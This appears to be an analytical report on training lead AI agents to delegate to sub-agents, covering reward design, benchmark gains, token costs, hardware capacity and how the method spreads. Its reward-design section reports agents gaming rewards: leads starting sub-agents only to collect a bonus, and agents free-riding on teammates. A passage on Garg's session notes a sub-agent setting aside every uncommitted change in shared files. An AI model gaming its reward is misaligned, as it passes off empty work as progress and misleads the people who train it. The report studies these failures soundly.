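| None (starting model) | 72.5% | 403 |
| Lead only | 70.4% | 422 |
| Lead and sub-agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 |
| Lead and sub-agents, judged reports | 73.5% | 244 |

Both simpler methods did worse than using no reinforcement learning. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The one-point gain from judged reports could therefore be chance, but the 39.5% cut in steps is more convincing. Because the judge has to see the correct answer, the method only works for tasks where the developer already has one.

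### Leads that never delegate, or delegate pointlessly

A lead agent that hasn't been trained to delegate does it badly. In early attempts it may score higher by doing all the work itself. Training then makes delegation rarer, until there are no attempts with sub-agents left to learn from. The Kimi Team calls this "serial collapse". To prevent it, they gave the lead agent extra reward for starting sub-agents.

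The bonus invites the opposite failure, in which the lead starts many sub-agents only to collect it. The Kimi Team therefore added a second bonus, for the share of subtasks that the sub-agents finish:

reward = *λ*₁ · (sub-agents started) + *λ*₂ · (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

They reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result counted.

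Moonshot also limited the number of steps on the longest path rather than the total number of steps. Suppose a lead takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The longest path is 31 steps. Adding a fourth sub-agent to help with the 10-step part leaves it at 31, but dividing the sub-agents' 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18 cuts it to 19. The limit therefore gives the lead a reason to balance the work, but it doesn't discourage wasting tokens on the shorter branches.

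Li and colleagues' training had a similar gap. They penalised long output from the lead and from the longest sub-agent, so the lead could add short sub-agents without penalty. Early in training, one lead was given the expression (*a* + *b*) × *c* + *d* − *e* + *f* and started five sub-agents at once: one for *a* + *b*, one for (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and so on up to the whole expression. Most of them repeated one another's work, and the last two ran out of tokens. This behaviour disappeared as training went on.

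Another remedy is to penalize token use directly. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained teams without a lead and deducted up to a quarter of a successful team's reward, depending on how many tokens it used. A team that succeeded with half its token allowance received 0.875 instead of 1. Failed teams had no deduction, because a penalty might have taught them to give up early.

Their experiments also show that rewarding agents individually can discourage cooperation. In one task, each of four agents held a private number, and an agent had to submit all four in order. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, the success rate was 13%, because agents learned to wait for the others' numbers without sending their own.

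Strong commercial models may also avoid delegation. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents build parts of AI systems, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never started a sub-agent when delegation was optional. When the instructions required delegation, one model did better and the other did worse. So a lead agent that works alone isn't necessarily making a mistake, and a reward that always favours delegation would be wrong for some tasks.

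### Gains in accuracy

Moonshot's swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, a test of filling in tables from the web, the swarm raised the score for individual entries from 72.7% to 79.0%. On tests that Moonshot designed to reward parallel work, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

A single agent can achieve most of the BrowseComp gain without a swarm. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its old context whenever the window filled up scored 74.9%, which accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points and leaves 3.5 for the swarm. The Kimi Team reports that the swarm also did better for a given number of steps on the longest path, but that measure leaves out most of the work done in parallel. These scores also don't isolate the effect of training, because they don't include a swarm whose lead agent had not practised delegation.

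Li and colleagues did count tokens. They compared three 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3: one that answers without long reasoning, the same model trained to delegate, and Qwen's own longer-thinking version. Average token use is in brackets.

| Test | Original model | Trained to delegate | Longer-thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long arithmetic | 68% (2,028) | 83% (1,705) | 69% (6,306) |
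| MATH, hardest level | 50% (1,124) | 57% (932) | 66% (4,913) |
| AIME | 47% (3,928) | 47% (1,850) | 81% |
| MuSiQue (questions that connect several facts) | 35% (2,417) | 51% (810) | not tested |

Training to delegate improved scores on three of the four benchmarks and reduced token use on all four. On AIME, a set of hard competition math problems, it halved token use but did not change the score. The longer-thinking version scored 34 points higher on AIME, but it needs a much larger token budget. When Li and colleagues limited it to 8,192 tokens per problem, it scored only 20%.

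The arithmetic result is also less impressive than it looks. Arithmetic divides perfectly into subtasks, and the training limit of 1,024 tokens applied to each agent separately, so a team could use more tokens in total than a single agent. The single agent that Li and colleagues trained on the same sums with the same reward was a weak baseline. With budgets above about 1,500 tokens, it did worse than the untrained model, probably because the penalty for long output was too harsh.

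Two other studies each tested a single agent and a team before and after training, so we can check whether training increases the team's advantage. The last column gives the change in that advantage, in points.

| Test | One agent | Team | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, table entries (Xu and colleagues) | 20.1% → 28.1% | 31.2% → 40.0% | +0.8 |
| Seven sets of short questions (Xu and colleagues) | 48.3% → 57.0% | 51.3% → 59.0% | −1.0 |
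| BrowseComp (Wu and colleagues) | 59.0% → 66.5% | 58.0% → 73.5% | +8.0 |

Wu and colleagues found that delegation did not help before training but added seven points afterwards, whereas Xu and colleagues found that training helped the single agent and the team about equally.

The most likely reason for the difference is how the single agents were trained. Xu and colleagues trained a separate single agent on the same data, with the same search tools and up to 50 turns per task. Wu and colleagues took the model they had trained for teamwork and turned delegation off. That model had not been trained to work alone, so the 8-point gain probably overstates the benefit of delegation. Xu and colleagues' comparison is fairer in training, but their team could use far more turns than the single agent when tested.

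In Wu and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning also accounts for little of the improvement. Training the model on examples raised the agent team's score from 58.0% to 72.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 73.5%. Three larger models that the researchers had not trained gained between 6 and 9 points from the same team set-up, although their developers may already have trained them to delegate.

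The best evidence that training lets a model make good use of more sub-agents comes from Xu and colleagues, who varied the number. The untrained model's score rose at first but had begun to fall by ten sub-agents, perhaps because the lead agent could not sort out conflicting reports. The trained model was still improving at ten. A second rise in capability, like the one from inference-time compute, would require this kind of continued improvement, but the experiment covered only a tenfold range.

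Jha and colleagues came closest to comparing methods with equal budgets in both training and use. Agents had to find the exit of a maze, and any one of them could succeed alone. Teams of six that had learned to share discoveries succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six separate agents with the same number of training attempts and the same token allowance each. With four agents, the advantage was too small to be statistically reliable, and with the largest teams, both methods' success rates approached 100%. They used one training run per method and a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. They did not compare the team with a single agent that had all six token allowances and could remember where it had been.

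### Gains in speed

The reported gains in speed are larger and more consistent than the gains in accuracy. On WideSearch, Moonshot's swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. That gain is small relative to the swarm's maximum size, which according to Kimi's announcement is 100 sub-agents making up to 1,500 tool calls. Amdahl's law would predict a gain this small if even a fifth of the work had to happen in sequence.

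The swarm saved more time at harder targets. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time increased almost fourfold and the swarm's about 2.7-fold. The technical report overstates this advantage by describing the swarm's time as nearly constant.

Wu and colleagues' method shortened the longest path without any reward for speed. The total number of steps also seems to have fallen by roughly a quarter, from about 545 to 418, based on multiplying each longest path by the reported ratio of total to longest-path steps. Better reports may have saved the lead agent some follow-up searches, but Wu and colleagues did not measure this. They also counted steps rather than minutes, and one slow web page can delay a whole group of sub-agents.

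### Training for larger teams

Training on very large teams in the same way would be extremely expensive. R1-Zero generated 512 answers at each training step. If the 1,000-agent Fermat team produced each answer instead, using 2 billion output tokens per answer, one step would take about a trillion tokens. Each step would cost $51 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, and R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Even if a company's own costs were a hundredth of that price, the training would cost over $5 billion.

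Developers will therefore probably train small teams and hope that the skill carries over to larger ones. Jha and colleagues' results are encouraging up to a point. Their teams trained with four agents and still did much better than the alternatives at collecting private numbers when tested with eight and twelve, but every method did poorly with sixteen.

Even small teams take a lot of compute to train. Xu and colleagues used about 3,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Generating the model's attempts took up nearly 90% of each training step, mainly because the rest of the system had to wait for the slowest ones. They also stopped sub-agents from starting their own sub-agents, because allowing it made training unstable. A hierarchy with several levels, which theory suggests very large teams need, is therefore harder to train and takes more compute.

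AI companies with far more computing power are working on the problem. In a November 2026 job listing for a *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*, Anthropic calls training Claude to work in large groups "a new axis for scaling test time compute". The job includes building environments "to train groups of Claudes how to solve problems together efficiently" and creating a new test of how large teams interact. Such a test could show how much of the gain comes from teamwork rather than from using more tokens, if single agents got the same token budget.

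The salary suggests that Anthropic takes the idea seriously, but a job listing isn't evidence that the idea works. Ho and Denain had already noticed in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all advertising for multi-agent expertise.

### The same effort spent on a single agent

Training a team uses computation that could train a single agent for longer. If a team's attempt takes ten times as many tokens as a single agent's, the single agent can practise ten times as often on the same training budget. Training a single agent also avoids the problem of dividing credit among sub-agents. And a single agent could learn to get many of the benefits of a team by keeping notes and clearing its context at the right moments. K2.5 gained 14 points on BrowseComp just by discarding its old context according to a fixed rule, and an agent that had learned what to keep might gain more.

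One argument for delegation is that a single agent, however well trained, still works in sequence and through one context window. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the untrained single agent soon stopped improving as it got more turns. But they don't report how the trained single agent's performance changed with more turns, so we can't tell whether training removes this limit.

A direct test would train two copies of one strong model with equal computation, rather than equal numbers of questions. One copy would practise alone, with tools for managing its own context, and the other would practise as a lead with sub-agents. Researchers would then test each copy both alone, with repeated attempts allowed, and in a team, at token budgets from one ordinary run up to a thousand times that. Some tasks should be hard to divide, because the published training studies rely heavily on search and arithmetic.

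If the team-trained copy pulled further ahead as the budget grew, delegation could count as a new way of scaling. If the solo-trained copy kept up, most of the gain from training teams would be in speed. Xu and colleagues' study is the closest existing experiment. It used a small model, matched the data but not the computation, and gave the team a larger budget for each task. Even so, training increased the team's advantage by less than one point.

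## Token use, price and computing capacity

Running teams of agents takes money for tokens and enough data-centre chips to process them, however well developers train the teams. Demand for tokens has grown so quickly since reasoning models appeared that supply is already short.

### How fast token use has grown

Each published count of tokens covers only part of the market. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports that Google's monthly total more than doubled between May and June 2025, to 980 trillion, and later reached 1.3 quadrillion. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a later figure of over 3.2 quadrillion. In China, daily use rose about 1,400-fold, from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). This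 growth reflects more users and more requests as well as longer requests, so the totals don't show how much of it came from reasoning.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives more detailed figures. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use models from many companies, processed 127 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025. In the following year it processed 3.13 quadrillion, 25 times as many, while spending rose ninefold.

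Agents account for most of the recent growth in token use. OpenRouter sorts its customers' access keys by usage patterns, such as how often they are used to call tools and how quickly requests follow one another. Agent-like keys accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, but only 21% of requests. In October, their requests averaged 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for human-like keys, and their conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with 6. If each turn is one request, an agent's conversation uses about 9.7 million tokens, roughly 460 times the 21,000 or so in a person's.

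By comparison, longer thinking used up to 30 times as many tokens in Ord's analysis, and Anthropic's teams of agents used nearly four times as many as its single agents. The move from chatting to single agents has therefore probably raised token use per conversation far more than moving from single agents to today's teams would. The comparison with longer thinking is loose, because longer thinking adds output tokens, while about 99% of an agent's tokens are input.

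The share of tokens that comes from sub-agents is unknown. OpenRouter's data counts an API key as an agent whether it runs one agent or a team. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes sub-agents in its count of the agents a researcher runs at once, but doesn't separate them from the agents that people start. Agent use can also grow without much delegation. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) summarises a talk by David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, where a single agent with one system prompt does nearly every kind of job.

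### Why token counts can mislead

Most of an agent's input is cached text from earlier steps, which is cheap to process again. On average, OpenRouter's customers pay nearly 8 times as much for an uncached input token, and 28 times as much for an output token, as they do for a cached input token.

Suppose 1% of the 86,200 tokens in the average agent request are output, and an assumed 90% of the input tokens are cached.

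| Kind of token | Number | Relative price | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 76,800 | 1 | 45% |
| Uncached input | 8,500 | 8 | 40% |
| Output | 860 | 28 | 14% |

A request with the same number of tokens would cost about four times as much if none of them were cached. This puts teams at some disadvantage, because the provider charges the uncached price when a new sub-agent first reads a specification, unless the sub-agent's prompt opens with the same text as another agent's and the provider lets them share a cache.

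Token prices also differ between models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in early December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. These shares imply that closed models' tokens cost about ten times as much on average, so a customer who switches to an open model can use many more tokens for less money.

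Some token spending is wasted. According to Wroblewski, Cramer said that Intercom, another software company, had reportedly found that about 60% of its token spending went on agents checking the status of proposed code changes. Software that wakes an agent only when something has changed avoids most of that expense.

### Prices for old and new capabilities

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance fell around five- to tenfold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the cost burden of reasoning falls, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Gundlach and colleagues used some of Epoch AI's data.

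Meanwhile, the newest models have become more expensive per token. Tunguz points out in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. A team of older or smaller models gets cheaper every year, but teams with weak sub-agents lost much of their advantage in two of the equal-budget studies. A team that needs the best available model in every role can't count on falling prices.

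The average price that customers pay is a poor measure of either trend. On OpenRouter, it fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens between January and late November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) attributes most of that fall to changes in how customers used models, and less of it to price cuts.

### How much more a task can cost

The OpenRouter figures allow a rough estimate of what a single agent's task costs today. In the week of 9 November, agents paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens, so one conversation costs about

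112 turns × 86,200 tokens × $0.12 per million = $1.16

The $1.16 estimate combines averages from different weeks, and a turn may not always be a full request. Still, the single agents in Vals AI's tests built a web application for $1.22 or $4.08 at medium effort, which suggests that the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

The number of tenfold increases in spending that fit before the AI costs as much as the human work it replaces is

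log₁₀(cost of the human work / cost of the AI's work)

At $120 an hour, the rate for the software engineers in METR's data, an hour of human work costs 103 times as much as the conversation. The price of the conversation could therefore increase tenfold twice and still be lower than the price of the hour of human work. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Human work replaced | AI cost | Human cost | Tenfold increases |
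|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $1.16 | $120 | 2.0 |
| 15 minutes | $1.16 | $30 | 1.4 |
| Eight hours | $1.16 | $960 | 2.9 |
| One hour, with a model ten times as expensive | $11.60 | $120 | 1.0 |
| One hour, after prices fall five- to tenfold | $0.12 to $0.23 | $120 | 2.7 to 3.0 |

The biggest uncertainty is how much human work an average conversation replaces, which OpenRouter doesn't measure. But the teams in Vals AI's tests cost two to five times as much as a single agent, which would be affordable in every row of the table. A team that cost a thousand times as much as one agent would have to replace more than $1,160 worth of work, or nearly ten hours, to pay for itself.

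People who run agents continuously have much less room to increase spending. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, had a monthly bill of $1.3 million for 100 coding agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $13,000 per agent, or about $3,000 in an optimised set-up. An engineer who works 160 hours a month at $120 an hour costs $19,200. That is 1.5 times the cost of one of Steinberger's agents and 6.4 times the cost of an optimised one, so even the optimised agents would cost as much as an engineer before spending rose tenfold. An agent that works day and night may do more than one engineer's work, which would leave more room.

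Some organisations already spend more on agents than the same hours of human work would cost. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Eight hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour would cost $960. The median would rise from $600 to $7,000 in about three and a half months at the recent growth rate estimated in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI is an unusual customer, because it pays its own computing costs instead of the public price, and its researchers' time is probably worth far more than $120 an hour.

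The cost of human work doesn't limit spending on AI when no person could do the work at any price, or could do it in time. OpenAI, for example, spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How many agents the hardware can run

A team that one customer can afford may still be too large for millions of customers to run at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware of the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its scarcity limits how many chips manufacturers can make. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

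Suppose a billion people use AI, 1% of them run teams of agents for two hours a day, and the hardware can run 100 million agents on the best models at once. If use is spread evenly over the day, about 833,000 teams run at any moment, and each can have 120 agents. That is 2.1 tenfold increases from one agent per user. The next table shows the increases for other shares of users, hours and models, with the number of agents per team in brackets.

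| Share of users who run teams | Best models, two hours a day | Best models, all day | Cheap models, two hours a day | Cheap models, all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 (120) | 1.0 (10) | 3.4 (2,400) | 2.3 (200) |
| 10% | 1.1 (12) | 0 (1) | 2.4 (240) | 1.3 (20) |

All these figures are too high because companies also need chips for training and ordinary chats, and because many people work at the same hours. If teams received a quarter of the capacity, every figure would fall by 0.6.

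A thirtyfold rise in tokens per task, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, would match the largest rise from longer thinking. A user could afford that for a task worth an hour of an engineer's time. If none of the hardware were needed for other uses, it could supply this many tokens from the best models to 1% of users for two hours a day, but not to 10%. Delegation could therefore raise a minority of users' token use per task as much as longer thinking did, but most people would have to use cheaper models or wait for more chips.

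New chips are arriving quickly, though the estimates of how quickly depend on the measure:

- The capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.
- The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, report. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold.
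- All the AI chips in existence have together gained about 3.3-fold a year in computing power since 2022, by the estimate of Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

Computing capacity will take 18 months to grow another tenfold if it grows 4.6-fold a year, or 29 months at 2.6-fold. If the price of a given capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, what users can afford will grow faster than what the hardware can supply. The gap may be smaller than these rates suggest, because prices fall partly as developers get the same result with less computation, which also lets the same chips run more agents.

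Memory limits how many agents can run, as well as how many chips manufacturers can build. The cached copy of an agent's context has to stay in memory between steps. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that this threatens to worsen the existing shortage of memory chips. So cached tokens, though the cheapest for users, take up a lot of scarce memory. Splitting a task among agents shortens each one's context, but a hundred agents working at once still need space for a hundred contexts, while a single agent that clears its context between parts needs space for only one.

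Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than global inference capacity, according to trends estimated in Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Tunguz quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, who expected too little capacity to meet demand in both 2026 and 2027. Jassy has a commercial interest in describing demand as strong, but the price of renting AI chips gives his claim some support. It rose in November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Companies are responding by spending more on computing. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

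If computing capacity ran short, providers would raise prices or limit use. People would still use agent teams, but only the teams doing the most valuable work would keep growing.

### Whether cheaper tasks would raise total use

Delegation could also reduce the number of tokens a task needs, as it did for the small models that Li, Chen and colleagues trained. Total use might still rise, because people would start using AI for tasks that were previously too expensive. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

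The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If delegation cuts the tokens and the cost of each task by a factor of *k*, and the elasticity is *ε*, then

number of tasks grows by *k*^*ε*, and total tokens by *k*^(*ε* − 1)

Total token use rises only if *ε* is greater than 1. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives OpenRouter's elasticity for three periods of 2026. The table shows the effect of each elasticity when delegation halves the tokens per task, and includes a lower value for comparison.

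| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (second quarter) | × 45 | × 23 |
| 1.6 (third quarter) | × 3.0 | × 1.5 |
| 1.2 (fourth quarter, to 16 November) | × 2.3 | × 1.15 |
| 0.5 (hypothetical) | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |

The fall in elasticity from 5.5 to 1.2 is the main evidence against a large rebound. In the latest four weeks of the data, token use rose 39% while spending stayed flat, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes this as a sign that the paradox is losing force, but overstates the change by describing the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero. At zero, spending would fall as fast as prices.

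When an agent rereads more cached text, token use rises and the average price per token falls, even if no provider has cut a price. OpenRouter's measure counts this as a response to lower prices. Changes in how customers used models account for most of the fall in the average price, so both elasticities, 5.5 and 1.2, are probably poor guides to how many new tasks people would attempt if each cost less. The data also leave out subscriptions and purchases made directly from AI companies.

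The best evidence for a rebound comes from OpenAI's researchers, who don't pay for their own tokens. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers did. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Agent use grew in every category of research work, not just the coding that researchers used to do themselves, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. Some of this growth came from better models and a larger supply of computing power, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a lower price, but they suggest that skilled workers can find many more uses for agents when cost isn't an obstacle.

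People's time may then limit demand more than price does. According to Wroblewski, Cramer called human attention the limiting factor at Sentry. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If every task needs ten minutes of someone's attention, one person can supervise only 48 tasks in an eight-hour day, even if the tokens are free.

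Delegation could relax this limit by having a lead agent brief the sub-agents and check their work. If a lead could run ten such tasks for the same ten minutes of a person's attention, one person could oversee 480 tasks a day, and total token use could rise tenfold with no change in price. The lead would have to catch most of its sub-agents' mistakes, because otherwise people would spend the saved time checking the results.

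## How fast efficient delegation could spread

A shortage of chips limits how many teams can run at once, but a better way of dividing work can still reach everyone who has chips. To raise capability as widely as inference-time compute did, delegation has to spread between AI developers, from developers to users, and between tasks within each organisation. Reasoning models spread between developers and reached users in about a year. Spreading between tasks was less of an obstacle for them, because a model that thinks for longer needs no new instructions when its user switches from chemistry to tax law.

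### From one developer to another

A harness is ordinary software, so a developer can add sub-agents to an existing model without retraining it. Wu and colleagues used their team set-up to improve three larger models by 6 to 9 points without training those models. Models can also do some of the work on the harness. *Unhobbling agent harnesses* (Martin, 2026) offers two commands that help a developer find and fix the parts of a harness that hold a model back.

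Much of the method is already public. Anthropic has described the rules its 2025 research system used to divide work, and Moonshot published the reward formula for its agent swarm. Users can also see much of what happens inside a team of agents. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which Claude Code's lead agent checked on a sub-agent and retrieved its entire transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long.

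A rival could run the product on its own tasks, collect such transcripts, and train a model to imitate them, although the big providers' terms forbid using their output to build competing models. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that imitation would work, since nearly all of their team's improvement came from training on example runs.

Developers would quickly adopt a more efficient delegation method, because one that gave the same result with half the tokens would let them serve about twice as many customers with the same chips.

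Such copying took only months for reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on AIME 2024. Ten weeks later DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, which scored 52.5%. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8%, compared with the 74.4% that OpenAI had announced for the full o1. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much.

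Imitation was faster still. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its own models. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6%. At the end of January, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported another 32-billion-parameter model, trained on just 1,000 worked examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours, and the model scored 56.7%.

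Reasoning soon became standard in leading models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, routinely reasoned before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in April with reasoning switched on by default. In August, 11 months after o1, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a system that determined when to reason for longer.

These dates probably make copying look faster than it was, because DeepSeek and others may have been working on reasoning before OpenAI announced o1. But rivals could learn less from o1 than they can from today's agent products, because OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought.

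A more important difference is that o1 made a large gain visible to everyone at once. No published system has shown a comparable gain from delegation at equal cost, so rivals don't yet have an obvious target to copy. The four months between o1 and R1 suggest how quickly rivals might follow such a result, but they don't help predict when it will come.

### What could keep it with a few developers

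Developers may keep their best methods private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic also protects what it knows about delegation, rivals would have to rediscover it or infer it from the product.

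Discovering a method also takes far more computation than imitating one. Xu and colleagues used about 3,000 H100-hours to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to delegate by reinforcement learning. That is more than 400 times what was needed to train *s1*, a model with eight times as many parameters. The ratio is only a rough indication because the two projects taught different skills by different methods. But it suggests that the first developer to train a very good lead agent would have to do most of the computation, and that followers could catch up with much less if they could get good examples.

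Good examples of large teams will be harder to get. A customer can watch a lead direct five sub-agents on a laptop, but a rival that wanted to record a lead directing 999 would have to pay for the run. To use the skill, it would also need infrastructure like that of the second Fermat run, with a virtual machine for each agent. Small-team delegation is therefore likely to spread much faster than the ability to run a thousand agents.

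### The usual size and cost of improvements after training

Delegation is one of several methods that improve a model after its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They covered tool use, prompting, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating better training data. For each method, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark.

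Most of the methods helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. When a method required extra training, that training typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. If each GPT generation is a hundredfold increase in training computation, as Ord estimates, then on a logarithmic scale a fivefold gain is about a third of a generation and a twentyfold gain is about two-thirds.

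A developer can't simply multiply these gains, because two methods may fix the same weakness. Researchers also measured each gain on benchmarks they had chosen to demonstrate the method, so the gain on ordinary work was probably smaller.

Reasoning models later fitted the pattern fairly well. Epoch AI's central estimate was a tenfold gain for less than 20% more training computation. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its V3 model into R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3. A tenfold gain from delegation at a similar cost would not be unusual for methods of this kind, and dozens of companies could afford it.

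Some of the benefit may need no training. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents at building a whole program from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks.

Zhang then traced that larger gain mostly to the team's better checking. In one of the two benchmarks, the agent could run a finished reference program to see how its own should behave. Zhang added one sentence telling a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to probe this program first, and the agent achieved most of the team's gain on hard tasks at a fraction of the cost. With a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, single agents checked their own work more, and the gain from sub-agents shrank.

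A one-sentence prompt instruction can spread to developers within a day. Much of what people now learn from teams of agents may therefore spread as improvements to single agents, first through prompts and then through training. Capability would still rise, but the increase would not show up in a survey that counted sub-agents.

### From developers to users

AI companies can bring delegation to millions of users with a software update. Anthropic did this on a small scale by October 2025. According to a product manager's note quoted by Willison, Claude Code sent searches of a user's code to a built-in sub-agent running on Haiku 4.5, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 remained the default model. This division of labour was cheaper, and users didn't have to design it themselves.

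Companies have introduced larger teams of agents more cautiously. Anthropic launched agent teams, in which Claude starts and supervises several separate sessions, alongside Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), still described the feature as experimental in September. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both built sub-agents into their products, according to Vals AI. Anthropic's documentation says Claude automatically delegates a task when the task matches a sub-agent's description, so some people use delegation without asking for it.

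It is much less clear how many companies use teams of agents. Lattimer and colleagues, citing a McKinsey survey, say that 40% of large US companies are expanding their use of agents this year. That figure includes single agents, which probably make up most of the total.

The experience of Cognition, which makes a coding agent, gives a better idea of the pace. In mid-2025 its co-founder Walden Yan advised most developers not to build multi-agent systems, because agents working in parallel made conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition had begun to deploy some. The designs that worked used an easier form of teamwork, in which several agents contributed ideas or checks but only one wrote the code. Yan found little meaningful adoption of swarms in which many agents write at once.

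Other products lag behind the models they run. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) describes adding passphrases to a file-sharing application with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The agent divided the feature into ten subtasks and did them one at a time, though Lynch thought they could easily have run in parallel. Some may have depended on others, since a web page that asks for a passphrase needs somewhere to store it, but probably not all ten did. In February 2025, Lynch had expected coding agents to catch up with the models within six months. Twenty months later, he still considered the agents the bottleneck.

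Users could adopt a reasoning model without changing the rest of their software. They chose it from a menu, or the provider chose it for them. Delegation can spread in the same way through finished products such as Claude Code, to which a user hands a whole task. Adoption is harder for a company that has built its own agents, because it must decide which ones to keep, what information each may access and who is responsible for the combined result.

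### From one task to another

Garg's session shows why a division of work that suits one job may not suit the next. Four sub-agents were working on the same software. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel turned roughly 25 minutes of work into 12. But two sub-agents were changing the same area of the code, and each had to learn its structure and testing conventions separately. Another temporarily set aside every uncommitted change in the shared files while the others were still writing, which could have broken something but didn't.

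Garg concluded that tasks requiring the same background knowledge should usually stay with one agent, and wrote four rules for later sessions. Under one of them, the lead agent should run two to four sub-agents at a time and consider merging tasks before starting five or more. The rules came from work with Claude Sonnet 5, and Garg warns that another model might need a different balance. They are based on a few of one engineer's sessions, and partly on the lead agent's own account of what went wrong.

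Whether an organisation works out rules for dividing up a task depends on how often the task comes up. If finding a good division costs *C* and saves *s* each time, it pays for itself after *C*/*s* uses. For example, if an engineer who costs $120 an hour takes four hours to find a division that saves $2 per task, it takes 240 tasks to recover the $480. A bank that checks thousands of loan applications will reach that number within days, while a team that plans one office move a year never will.

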